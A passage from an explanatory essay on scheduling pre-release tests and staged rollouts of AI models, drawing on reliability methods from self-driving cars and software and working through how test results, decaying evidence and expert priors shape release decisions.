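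In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that deployment under uncertainty may be tolerable if feedback quickly reduces that uncertainty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited period. Safe operation then raises the estimate for later stages.

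Experience with the first users may not fully apply to the rest. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving cars in which confidence starts at 80%. It rises to 84.4% after 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, and to 89.9% if 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting are added. But further experience in the earlier setting soon adds very little.

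A developer also has to choose how many users to include in each stage. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) set a budget for the total harm from a new product and a limit on the chance of exceeding it. At each stage, their algorithm picks the largest group of users that keeps this chance within the stage's share of the limit. If an overall limit of 5% is split equally across four stages, each stage's share is about 1.3%. When the algorithm estimates that the budget has run out, nobody else receives the product.

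This method assumes that giving the product to one user doesn't affect another. It is much better suited to a feature that annoys the people using it than to a model that helps one user attack a stranger. Average results from the early stages also give little warning of a rare catastrophe.

Evidence about a released model can go out of date. In the model in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, the belief drifts towards a long-run average π when nobody is testing:

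p after time t = π + (starting p − π) e^(−λt)

λ measures how fast the truth changes. Suppose new tools, further training and better safeguards give a π of 20% and a λ of 1 per year. If a developer tests until the risk is 3%, the risk takes about six months to drift back up to 10%, compared with about two months if the developer stops at 8%. A developer that stops testing earlier before release therefore has to test again much sooner afterwards.

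If each round of testing has a fixed cost, the best policy eventually either settles into a regular cycle or stops. Under this policy, a decision maker can also fall into a "learning trap", in which she starts out very uncertain and never finds a round worth running, although she would have kept testing indefinitely if she had started with better information. When the world changes faster, more frequent testing isn't always better, because each result also goes out of date sooner.

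### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities are the least reliable input to all these schedules. Developers know roughly what a test costs, but few have run it on enough confirmed dangerous models to know how often the test misses one.

Developers can measure some of this by planting dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer plants a dangerous ability in 20 copies of a model, each in a different way, and its evaluations find all 20. Starting from a uniform prior, the developer can be 95% sure that the evaluations would miss less than about 13% of such copies. To be 99% sure that the miss rate is below 0.1%, it would need 4,602 detections without a miss, the same number as for the reactor. Even then, the result would apply only to real dangers that resemble the planted ones.

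Experts have to supply the rest. They can probably answer a narrow question, such as how many of 100 dangerous models the suite would miss, more easily than they can state the overall risk. They should answer before they see the results, and they can give ranges. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes, requires only partial statements of belief. The assessor considers every prior distribution that agrees with those statements and uses the one that gives the most cautious conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, similarly find the lowest probability of future operation without failure across a collection of inference problems.

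The developer can then recalculate the schedule with different values to find out which disagreements matter. The table shows the results for the three-test example as the chance that testing is broken varies.

| Chance that testing is broken | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 1.3% | Suite, trial |
| 1.3% to 1.9% | Suite, trial, check |
| 1.9% to 24% | Suite, check, trial |
| 24% to 52% | Check, suite, trial |
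| Above 52% | Withhold the model without testing |

If one expert says 3% and another says 20%, the best plan is the same, so the developer doesn't have to settle the disagreement before testing. With the other values unchanged, that plan also remains best for any initial risk between about 11% and 42%, or if the trial misses up to half of dangerous models instead of 20%.

Changing one value at a time can give false reassurance. Suppose the initial risk changes to 35%, the chance of broken testing to 20% and the share of dangerous models the trial misses to 40%. Any one of these changes alone leaves the risk after three good results below 7%. Together they leave it at 11.4%, so the developer should not release the model even if it passes every test.

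A developer that used these pessimistic values to plan its tests would run none of them, since no result could lead to release. It makes more sense to choose the tests using central estimates and base the release decision on the pessimistic ones. The developer can also look for an extra test that would satisfy both. In this example, a second independent suite as good as the first would lower the pessimistic risk to 7.1%.
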